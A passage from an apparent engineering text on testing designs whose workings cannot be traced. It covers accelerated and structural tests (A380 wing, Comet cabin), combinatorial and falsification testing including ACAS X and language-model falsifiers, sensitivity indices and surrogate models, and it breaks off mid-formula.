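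A test chamber also does not reproduce what people do with a product. Engineers who put a kettle through HALT might well loosen a badly fixed handle, the fault behind the ZWILLING recall, but they would not discover the problem with the open lid.

### Breaking a wing

Engineers also test large structures to failure, but with one specimen and a more exact target. They first load an airframe to its limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, and then towards its ultimate load, which is 1.5 times as high. In February 2006 Airbus did this with a wing of the A380, its new double-deck airliner. The wing withstood the limit load, as AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) notes, but broke before reaching the ultimate load. According to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006), the tip had bent upwards by 24.3 feet (7.4 metres)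 and the load had reached 1.45 times the limit when the wing broke. Alain Garcia, an Airbus executive quoted in HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*, put the load at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit. A load of 1.45 times the limit is 3.3 per cent below the target.

The test showed Airbus how strong the wing was and where it broke. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that the break was between the inner and outer engine mountings. Engineers could learn both facts from a test even if nobody understood the wing. But within three days, Airbus also said that the wing might need only "refinements at certain points". To say that with any confidence, its engineers had to know how load moves through a wing and how adding a little metal in one place would affect the rest.

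The battery bracket in the STPA example is a web of struts designed by an optimisation program. If one strut breaks 3 per cent too early, making it thicker might fix the bracket or might draw more load into the joint next to it, so the maker would have to build the thicker version and break that as well. Brackets are cheap, so the maker can break dozens, but somebody still has to choose which way to pull. A downward pull matches the weight of the battery but would not show what happens when a child hangs from the front.

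### The Comet's overloaded test section

HALT depends on the idea that higher stress exposes the same weakness sooner. But high stress can also hide a weakness, as it did in the Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) attributes the first accident, which killed all 35 people on board, to fatigue in the pressurised cabin.

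The manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested the Comet's cabin thoroughly by the standards of the time. It raised the pressure in a 26-foot front section to twice the working difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the British airworthiness requirements, believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, as concern about fatigue grew, the company applied the working pressure to the same section repeatedly. The section withstood about 18,000 applications before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

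One Comet broke up after 1,290 pressurised flights and a second after 900. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put the cabin of a third Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. It used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst as violently as a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence of where the failure began. The cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them in service and the rest simulated. Farnborough's engineers suggested that this might equal about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank test left out vibration and some other loads.

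Sir Arnold Hall, the establishment's director, suggested that de Havilland's section had lasted nearly six times as long because it had first been overloaded to twice the working pressure. Farnborough estimated that the stress at the edge of the skin near the window corner was 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. Doubling the pressure would raise it to 86,000, about 30 per cent more than the metal's strength of 65,000, so the metal at the corner must have stretched permanently instead of breaking. When the pressure fell, the skin around it sprang back, which left the stretched metal under much less tension on later cycles. The overload had strengthened the weakest point of the test section. No Comet in service had been overloaded this way, and the Farnborough cabin had never been above 1⅓ times the working pressure.

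The court accepted this only as a partial explanation and said that there could be no direct proof. De Havilland's section also ended in a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stress around them. The fatigue lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by at least 9 to 1, so chance could explain a 6-to-1 ratio between two specimens. The 20-to-1 ratio between the test section and the second aircraft lost is harder to attribute to chance, if that aircraft also failed from fatigue.

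De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, had known that the overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought 18,000 cycles was so many that the effect would not matter. The court considered that reasonable at the time. With an untraceable design, the engineers might not know that an overload could change the section's life, or whether it would lengthen or shorten it.

Reviewers can avoid misleading lifetime estimates by never basing them on a unit that has been through highly accelerated life testing (HALT), even if it looks undamaged. The court of inquiry into the Comet accidents made a similar recommendation for pressure cabins. It expected that manufacturers would have to test two complete cabins, one under steadily increasing load and the other under repeated cycles.

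## Searching automatically for conditions that cause failure

In highly accelerated life testing, engineers choose the stresses, and they could easily miss a combination like the −30°C and 20 grms that made the radar drop out. A program can choose the test conditions instead. It needs a way to set the inputs, a way to read the outputs and a rule for recognising a failure, but no account of how the design works. It can run the tests in simulation or on real equipment. Thompson's tone circuit took five seconds to test, so 1,500 automatic tests on the real chip would take about two hours.

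The simplest program picks conditions at random. It finds common failures quickly, but if one set of conditions in a million causes a failure, it will need a million tests on average to find it. A program can do better by covering combinations systematically, or by using the result of each test to choose the next.

### Covering every combination of a few settings

If heat, low voltage and vibration can each be on or off, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of settings.

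| Test | Heat | Low voltage | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. If a radar fails whenever heat and vibration are on together, test 3 reveals it. These tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three stresses are on. Software testers call such a table a covering array and the method combinatorial testing.

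Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and each group of three can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of these. About 13 well-chosen tests cover all 960, while 13 random tests would leave about 170 untried.

Whether it is enough to test every combination of three settings depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure. Rick Kuhn and others at NIST, the US standards institute, studied records of software failures, including 15 years of medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example with two factors, a failure that occurred when an altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. In the studies, which date from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most of the failures, and progressively fewer failures needed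 three or more (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016). According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, researchers have found no failure that needed more than six factors in thousands of failure reports.

LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which testing every pair of factors would have found from 50 to 97 per cent of faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests covering every combination of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

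### Designs without "if" statements

People wrote the software behind the NIST data, which may explain why its failures rarely involve many factors. In slides on combinatorial testing, SBA Research (2019) compares the failures with 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. In untested software, the number of factors behind a fault seems to be distributed much like the number of variables in a condition. Programmers rarely write a condition with ten variables, probably because they would struggle to understand it.

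In an untraceable design, a failure can depend on many factors at once. A unit in a neural network, for example, typically adds up many inputs and responds when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a network fails when at least nine of ten switches match a particular pattern. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations would cause the failure. If the pattern is equally likely to be any of the 1,024, the 13 tests have at most a 14 per cent chance of triggering it.

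The failures experimenters have found in evolved circuits mostly had a single trigger, such as a change of temperature or a move to another chip. This is weak evidence, because the experimenters mostly changed one thing at a time. SBA Research also points out that testing and use remove the faults with simple triggers first. An evolutionary search is a long series of tests, so it should remove simple failures too, but only those that occur under the conditions it included. Thompson's search, for example, did not test for failures caused by a light bulb. An engineer with time for only a few tests should therefore start with the conditions the design search left out.

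The number of tests grows quickly as more factors are tested in combination. If each factor has five levels, such as five temperatures, covering every combination of three factors takes at least $5^3 = 125$ tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least $5^6 = 15{,}625$. At five seconds per test, a chip could go through the larger set in about 22 hours, but that many crash tests would be impractical. The tests can also miss failures because they try only the chosen levels. Each of Hobbs's cracked solder joints failed at only one combination of temperature and vibration, which could easily fall between two levels.

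### Measuring how close a test came to failure

In falsification, a program searches for an input that makes a system, usually a simulated one, break a stated requirement. Engineers score each test by its distance from failure, called its robustness, because a long run of results marked only "pass" gives no information about where to search next.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated car with an automatic gearbox as their main example. Its speed $v$ must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is

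$$\rho = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} v(t).$$

A negative robustness value means that the car broke the requirement. The program chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, at evenly spaced times over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three of those times and none afterwards, the car reaches a speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and fails. Because the first run's robustness is close to zero, the program can try small changes to that run's ten numbers to look for a failure.

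The method works poorly when the score has flat stretches. Some of the car's requirements concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so most small changes to the throttle don't change the robustness at all. An engineer testing an evolved circuit could avoid some flat stretches by recording the output voltage instead of "right" or "wrong", as Thompson did with his integrator.

### Adaptive stress testing

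A search for only the lowest robustness may return a failure that would never happen in practice. For example, almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most likely way to reach a failure.

Their program chooses disturbances one step at a time, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. Somebody has to supply a model of how probable each disturbance is. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the reward is

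$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is how far the run stayed from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program loses about as much for one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as for ten with a probability of one half. If the bonus is large enough, the program first looks for any failure and then for a more likely path to one.

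To choose the disturbances, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a branching record of the choices it has tried. At each branch it picks the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that choice, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the branch, $N(s,x)$ counts how often the program has chosen $x$ there, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The second term is large for choices it has rarely tried. From time to time it also adds a new disturbance to the branch. When it runs off the end of the record, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update $Q$ for every choice on the way.

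The program picks the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator and can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's state.

### Near misses with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched automatically for conditions that cause failure in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them the prototype software as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

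The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft. The starting positions and speeds came from a statistical model of American radar data, and the selection favoured encounters likely to end badly. Both aircraft carried the collision avoidance system ACAS X. The simulated pilots obeyed its instructions exactly, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

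The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one case, the two aircraft passed through each other's altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft when the climb began. In some others, the pilot flew hard against the instruction before obeying it, which real pilots do not normally do.

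The search began from dangerous starting positions and was designed to cause collisions, so the 18 per cent is not an accident rate. On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS, the system it was to replace.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several, ACAS X instructed all three pilots to hold the same climb rate, so the aircraft approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which arises because the systems coordinate in pairs. Finding it is good evidence that the method detects real design faults.

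Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one of them. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X sometimes gives instructions later than TCAS, which avoids needless alarms but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast.

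The comparison would suit the home battery, whose maker could run the AI-generated charging controller against a conventional program in simulation and search for afternoons on which only the AI-generated controller overheats a cell. This would exclude days too hot for any controller to handle. Someone would still have to estimate how likely each afternoon is, and the simulation would have to account for the cells aging.

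### How current search programs compare

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, tests falsification programs on the same requirements, giving each program ten runs per requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per run. The results show how much the choice of program matters.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the car that must stay below 120. A program called ForeSee made it fail in eight of ten runs. Random search and three of the other programs never did, including ATheNA, whose makers had reverse-engineered the car and set their program to favour high throttle and little braking. But random search was the fastest at breaking a limit on engine speed, needing about 8 simulations on average.

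Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a language model choose the inputs based on the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent tests. Their method ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competitors. The strongest competitor was FReaK, which fits a simplified model to its test results. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded and the average number of simulations in the successful runs.

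| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (7.6) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |

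The language model had only 100 simulations per run, to save money, so the results make it look somewhat worse at finding failures than it is. Even so, random search found the magnet's failure after an average of 39 simulations, while the language model missed it in nine runs out of ten.

The language model did well on the car because it could draw on what it had learned about throttles. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model numbered inputs and only the robustness of each test, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to make the car break the speed limit, and it failed in one run. When they gave it the input names and the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations. An untraceable design still has named inputs and outputs, so a language model can guess which conditions would make an ordinary device of that kind fail. The names help less if the device fails for a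 reason specific to its layout.

FReaK has also missed failures. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares the 2024 competitors and finds that FReaK needed very few simulations but found no violations of two requirements that a program based on decision trees did break. One was for a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system and the other for an engine's fuel control. By the 2025 competition, FReaK could find a violation of the jet's requirement in a single simulation. A maker who relied only on the 2024 version would have missed that the jet could fly into the ground.

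### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. They say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. Falsification programs have the same limitation.

The $3/n$ bound on the failure rate holds when random tests find no failures, but not when guided tests find none, because the program chose those tests for their scores and they are not a random sample. Even with random tests, the bound can mislead if real inputs differ from the tested ones. Random search ran 15,000 simulations of the car without breaking the speed limit, which puts the failure rate for random pedal movements below 1 in 5,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But a driver can break the limit just by holding the accelerator down, which happens far more often in real driving than in random pedal movements.

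An engineer who wants to draw a conclusion from a search that found no failures needs an argument about the conditions it did not try. A covering array provides one. If every failure requires a combination of at most three factors, and the right levels were chosen, 13 tests would have found them all. Khandait and colleagues describe another argument using Part-X, a program that divides the range of inputs into regions and estimates the probability that failures remain in them. It assumes that robustness is locally continuous, so nearby inputs usually give similar results.

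Each argument rests on an assumption about the design, and reviewers who cannot trace how the design works have little basis for either assumption. They can partly test the assumption of continuity by repeating tests with slightly different inputs. They can also check the search by running it on a version of the design with a known fault and counting how often it finds the failure.

### Harms outside the failure definition

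In one run, the simulated car reached 119.6 within 20 seconds and exceeded 120 shortly afterwards. The program correctly counted that run as a pass because the requirement covered only the first 20 seconds. If the speed itself was dangerous, the requirement was wrong, and no amount of searching would have shown it. Likewise, the ACAS X search would not count a violent manoeuvre that threw passengers against the ceiling as a failure, provided the aircraft stayed far enough apart.

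Engineers can write poor requirements for any design, but an explanation of how it works helps them notice what is missing. The reviewers of the microreactor might define failure as product leaving the block at more than 40°C. Every test could then pass even if the block had an internal hot spot, which the HAZOP team might also miss. Somebody who understood the channels would have asked for a sensor at that spot.

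A guided search can be worse than random testing at revealing a hot spot, because it runs most of its tests under the conditions where the outlet is hottest. If the hot spot forms at low flow, the liquid has more time to cool before it leaves, so the search will move away from those conditions. Random testing would include them occasionally, and an engineer might notice an odd smell or a rise in pressure.

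The reviewers can reduce the risk by taking their failure definitions from the hazards and deviations that STPA and HAZOP identify at the boundary of a design, and running a separate search for each definition. They should also record every output they can measure, even if no failure definition uses it, and keep part of the budget for random tests. For example, they could fit the microreactor with an inexpensive pressure gauge. If the pressure rose while the outlet stayed cool, they would have a new failure to define.

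## Sensitivity analysis: which conditions drive failure

A search program may find that the car radar drops out at −30°C and 20 grms of vibration, with a low supply voltage and a lorry in the next lane, but the maker still has to find out which of those conditions mattered. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each input contributes to changes in a system's output. Like the search, it doesn't require knowing how the design works.

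The obvious method, changing one factor at a time from normal conditions, can miss failures that require a combination of factors. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out an advantage of this method, which is that if the output changes, the engineer knows which factor changed it, at least from that starting point. But suppose cold and vibration are each put on a scale from 0, the mildest in use, to 1, the harshest, and the radar drops out only when both exceed 0.9. An engineer who starts with both at 0.5 can raise the cold to 1, return it to 0.5, and then do the same with the vibration, without ever seeing a failure.

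The problem gets worse with more factors. With ten factors on such scales, every one-at-a-time test from the centre lies inside a ball that fills only 0.25 per cent of the possible conditions. The method is still common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found it in 16 of the 65 engineering papers reviewed, although 51 of the 65 dealt with nonlinear models.

### First-order and total indices

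Global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors over their whole ranges. Its best-known measures are the Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output $Y$. The first-order index of a factor $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

*Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (Kozlova, Ahola and colleagues, 2023) explains the sensitivity index with about 1,000 runs in which every factor takes a random value. To get the index for temperature, an analyst sorts the runs by temperature, divides them into 20 groups of about 50, and averages the output in each group. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the outputs. If the averages barely differ, temperature has little effect by itself.

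The total index also counts what a factor does in combination with others:

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means every factor except $X_i$. The analyst holds the other factors still, measures how much the output varies with $X_i$, and averages the result over all the settings of the others. If the factors are independent, the gap between $T_i$ and $S_i$ is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving $X_i$.

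For the radar, let $Y$ be 1 if it drops out and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that cold and vibration are independent and equally likely to be anywhere on their scales. The radar then fails in $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of cases, and the variance of $Y$ is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. When the cold exceeds 0.9, the chance of failure is 0.1, and otherwise it is zero. The variance of that chance is $0.1 \times 0.1^2 - 0.01^2 = 0.0009$, so

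$$S_{\text{cold}} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0099} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

Vibration also gets 1/11. The remaining 9/11 comes from the interaction, so each total index is $1/11 + 9/11 = 10/11$.

The table compares this with three other designs that also fail 1 per cent of the time.

| The design fails when | First-order index of each factor | Interaction | Total index of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold exceeds 0.99 | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% and 0% |
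| Either factor exceeds 0.995 | 50% | Under 1% | 50% |
| Both factors exceed 0.9 | 9% | 82% | 91% |
| The two factors add up to more than 1.86 | 9% | 83% | 91% |

An analyst would read a low first-order index with a high total index as a fault that needs two conditions at once, like a minimal cut set with two members, so preventing either condition would prevent the fault. The first-order index of 9 per cent is the average reduction in variance from fixing the cold at a random value, which could be a severe one. It is not the share of failures that a heater would prevent, because a heater that kept the cold below 0.9 would prevent all of them.

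The last two rows are almost identical, although the designs behave differently. In the fourth design, extreme cold can cause failure even when vibration is milder. A heater that held the cold to 0.88 would prevent failure in the third design, but the fourth would still fail whenever vibration exceeded about 0.98. Plotting the failures distinguishes the two designs, because the failures fill a square in the third and a triangle in the fourth. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) shows the same effect with three factors that simply add up. The interaction grows as failure becomes rarer, so a large interaction does not prove that the factors influence one another physically.

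When two inputs interact, averaging over one can nearly hide the effect of the other. In *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues report results from a spacecraft re-entry simulator with 24 inputs. They classed as "best" the quarter of runs that landed nearest the target. When input *c* was in the lowest third of its range and input *f* was in the highest third, 82 per cent of runs were among the best. With *c* high and *f* low, the figure was 79 per cent. An analyst who averaged over *f* could easily conclude that *c* hardly mattered.

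### From 210 runs to 22,000

To estimate the indices, an engineer usually draws two tables of random settings, A and B, with $N$ rows each. For each of the $k$ factors, the engineer then makes another copy of A and replaces that factor's column with the one from B. Running every row takes

$$N(k+2)$$

tests, or 22,000 for 20 factors and $N = 1{,}000$. At five seconds a test, that is about 31 hours.

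The total index comes from comparing each row of A with its altered copy. With the formula in *Saltelli Algorithm*,

$$T_i \approx \frac{1}{2N\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(f(A)_j - f\big(A_B^{(i)}\big)_j\Big)^2,$$

where $f(A)_j$ is the result for row $j$ of A, and $A_B^{(i)}$ is the copy with column $i$ from B. Each comparison changes one factor, as in the simple method, but from 1,000 starting points. For a pass-or-fail output, the squared difference is 1 if exactly one of the two runs fails. With the radar, this happens in about 18 of every 1,000 pairs, and $0.018 / (2 \times 0.0099)$ is again 10/11.

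Morris screening is a cheaper first pass. The engineer starts at a random point and changes each factor once, by a step $\Delta$, without changing it back. This path takes $k+1$ runs and gives one "elementary effect" per factor,

$$d_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta},$$

where $e_i$ means that only factor $i$ changes. Ten such paths with 20 factors take 210 runs, or less than 20 minutes at five seconds each. If the average size of $d_i$ is close to zero, the engineer can drop the factor. If 5 of the 20 remain, the full analysis takes 7,000 runs instead of 22,000.

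A design that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail only about twice in 210 runs, so the engineer should screen with a measured output, such as signal strength, instead of "pass" or "fail". Even then, a factor that matters only under a narrow range of conditions could look negligible.

*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies Morris screening to a simulated patient on a ventilator, using seven inputs and 20 paths, for a total of 160 runs per version of the patient. When an input's effect varies a lot from path to path, the cause can be an interaction or a curved response, and the screening cannot distinguish them. The analysis also excludes runs that a classifier flagged, many of them because the volume of air delivered in each breath kept oscillating. Excluding these runs gives cleaner indices, but a hazard analyst would want to examine them first.

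### Average performance and rare failures

An engineer who calculates the indices for the wrong output can get the ranking backwards. Suppose each test of the radar lasts a minute and the output is the average signal. The strength of the incoming signal varies from test to test, which moves the average between 50 and 100. A half-second dropout lowers the average by less than 1 per cent. On these numbers, the incoming signal explains more than 99.99 per cent of the variance, while cold and vibration each have a total index of about 0.002 per cent, so most engineers would drop both from further tests.

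If the output is instead whether the radar dropped out at all, the index is zero for the incoming signal and 10/11 each for cold and vibration. Calculating indices for a failure indicator like this is a form of reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis.

This requires the engineer to observe many failures. Kozlova and colleagues estimated the indices of a standard test formula from 1,000 random runs and came within two percentage points of a method that used 21,000. Their approach can reuse tests that an engineer has already run. But 1,000 random tests of the radar would include only about ten dropouts, too few to fill 20 groups. If the failure occurred only when both factors exceeded 0.999, only about two pairs in a million would contain any information about it.

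One solution is importance sampling, where the engineer runs more tests in conditions likely to cause failure and gives each of those tests a smaller weight to compensate. In *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) reuse such tests from an earlier estimate of the failure probability, so the sensitivity analysis needs no new ones, although the engineer still has to find the failures first.

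### Conditions that vary together

Sobol indices are easy to interpret only if the factors are independent, and real conditions often aren't. Davies and Gundy-Burlet, in *Visualization of Global Sensitivity Analysis Results*, give an example from a bicycle ride with ten measured variables and 4,435 time steps. The calculated power was noisiest at high wind speeds while the rider was pedalling. The wind was strongest on the steepest descents, so Davies and Gundy-Burlet concluded that the calculation was least reliable when the cyclist was pedalling freely downhill. An analyst who treated wind and slope as independent might have tried to fix the wind sensor.

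Shapley effects, which come from game theory, are one answer. The analyst adds the factors one at a time, records how much more of the variance each explains when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For two factors,

$$\mathit{Sh}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V_1 + (V_{12} - V_2)\big],$$

where $V$ is the share of the variance that a factor or group explains. The results are never negative and always add up to one, even if the factors are correlated. As Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, shows, a fitted approximation of the system can keep the cost reasonable.

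For the radar, each factor's Shapley effect is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/11 + 10/11)$, or 50 per cent. It would also be 50 per cent if either condition alone could cause the failure, so Shapley effects cannot show whether a heater would be enough to prevent it.

They can also assign a share to a factor that has no effect. Suppose the analyst includes the reading of a dashboard thermometer that follows the cold exactly. Vibration's share rises to 64 per cent, and the cold and the thermometer get 18 per cent each, although unplugging the thermometer would change nothing. Il Idrissi and colleagues found the same effect with an input that was absent from their formula but correlated with one in it. They advise checking for such inputs beforehand.

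They also applied Shapley effects to a simplified river model in which the water overtops a dyke with a probability of 0.45 per cent a year. They used 200,000 runs, of which about 900 would be floods. In an earlier analysis of the water level, the river's flow and its downstream level mattered most. For floods, flow had the largest Shapley effect, at 24.3 per cent, but the friction of the riverbed came second at 22.6 per cent, ahead of the downstream level at 16.7 per cent.

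The other three inputs got about 12 per cent each. That is hard to believe for the length of the river stretch, which varies by only 10 metres either side of 5,000 and changes the water level by a couple of millimetres. Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the higher shares to interactions, but much of the 12 per cent probably comes from the estimation method. Their model of the COVID-19 epidemic shows a similar pattern. As they raised the threshold for a shortage of intensive-care beds until only 2.2 per cent of runs exceeded it, the shares of all 20 inputs became more equal, including those of 12 inputs that an earlier screening had removed as unimportant. An analyst can check for this by adding a random number that the design never receives and seeing whether its share is zero, as it should be.

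### Ranges, omitted factors and mechanisms

All these indices depend on the conditions as well as the design. If the maker sells the same radar in a colder country, where the cold exceeds 0.9 half the time, the radar will fail in 5 per cent of cases. The first-order index of vibration rises from 9 to 47 per cent, and that of cold falls to 5 per cent. The chip is just as sensitive to cold as before, but cold is now so common that vibration usually decides whether the radar fails. If the engineers never take vibration above 0.85, they will see no failures, so there will be no variance to divide.

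A sensitivity analysis produces no index for a factor that nobody varies. An analysis of Layzell's evolved oscillator would have missed the effect of the nearby computer if the computer had stayed switched on throughout. If an omitted factor changes during the tests, repeated runs with identical settings may give different results, so engineers testing real hardware should repeat some of their runs.

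The indices also don't show how the failure happens. Cold and vibration might open a cracked joint for half a second, or they might slightly shift the frequency at which the layout works. Both could produce the same indices, and a heater might prevent either failure. But a crack would grow with use, and the engineers could not tell from the indices whether to expect the failure to get worse.

### Unexpected influences on the Orion capsule

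NASA engineers used sensitivity analysis on simulated flights of the Orion spacecraft. In *Tool for Rapid Analysis of Monte Carlo Simulations*, Restrepo, McCall and Hurtado tested whether a program could identify causes of failure that engineers already knew. In simulations of an aborted launch that varied 409 inputs, the capsule tumbled in 391 runs, or 19.55 per cent. The program identified six aerodynamic inputs, the same ones that engineers had found by holding inputs constant one at a time. Holding the most influential one constant reduced the failures to 237. The reductions from holding each of the six constant separately add up to 595, more than the number of failures, which suggests that many failures occurred only when more than one of these inputs was unfavourable.

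In *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Orion GNC*, Pressburger, Hoelscher and colleagues analysed sets of 3,000 simulated re-entries, each with about 200 varying inputs. Their program moved a window along the range of each input and compared the success rate inside it with the overall rate, then did the same for pairs of inputs. The engineers already knew the main influences on each requirement, but the program also revealed secondary ones they had not known about, including the way plumes from the capsule's thrusters disturb the air flowing around it. This finding led to further studies, and the aerodynamics team began refining its model of the effect. The program could find this influence only because somebody had already put the plumes into the simulator as an uncertain input.

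Two inputs affected the temperature of the capsule's rear shell: how strongly the air tips the capsule, and how far its centre of gravity lies from its centreline. From their separate effects, the engineers would have expected only gradual changes in the failure rate, but when the two inputs were plotted together, the failures formed a diagonal band. The engineers could explain why both inputs mattered, since both change the angle at which the capsule meets the air. If the design had been untraceable, they would have seen the band but been unable to explain it.

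As the design improved, failures became too rare to analyse, so the team tightened the requirements until 10 to 30 per cent of runs failed. The team assumed that whatever caused a run to miss the stricter limit would also cause real failures, but this was wrong for landing accuracy. Runs missed the stricter limit more often at lower values of the tipping coefficient, but the three runs that landed far outside the main cluster all had high values.

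## Surrogate models that map where a design fails

The Orion team had to tighten its requirements because too few of its simulated flights failed. Another way to learn more from a limited number of runs is to fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the design, and study that instead. A laptop can evaluate a surrogate at a million combinations of conditions in about a minute, which is enough to map the whole failure region. The Princeton group's neural networks were also surrogates, but they predicted how different layouts would behave, whereas the surrogates described here predict how one fixed layout would behave under the conditions it might meet.

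As in falsification, each test needs a score as well as a pass or fail. For the car radar, the score could be the weakest signal during the test minus the weakest signal the car can use. This margin, $g(x)$, depends on the test conditions $x$, and the radar fails wherever $g(x) \le 0$.

### Predicting from one run

Engineers often use a Gaussian process for this, a method they also call kriging. It assumes that similar conditions give similar margins. Before any tests, the margin at every temperature has the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the margins at temperatures $x$ and $x'$ have the correlation

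$$\rho(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After one test at $x_1$ with the result $g_1$, the prediction and its standard deviation at any other temperature are

$$\mu(x) = m + \rho\,(g_1 - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 6 decibels, $s$ is 4 decibels and $\ell$ is 20°C, and a test at −20°C gives a margin of 2 decibels.

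| Temperature | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance that the radar fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20°C | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −30°C | 2.5 | 1.9 | 9% |
| −40°C | 3.6 | 3.2 | 13% |
| −60°C | 5.5 | 4.0 | 8% |

Far from the test conditions, the prediction returns to the average, so the surrogate predicts a larger margin for the radar at −60°C than at −30°C. An engineer would find that absurd because cold is bad for radars, but the surrogate's formulas don't include that knowledge.

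With more tests and more inputs, the formulas become

$$\mu(x) = m + k^{\top}K^{-1}(\mathbf g - m\mathbf 1), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - k^{\top}K^{-1}k,$$

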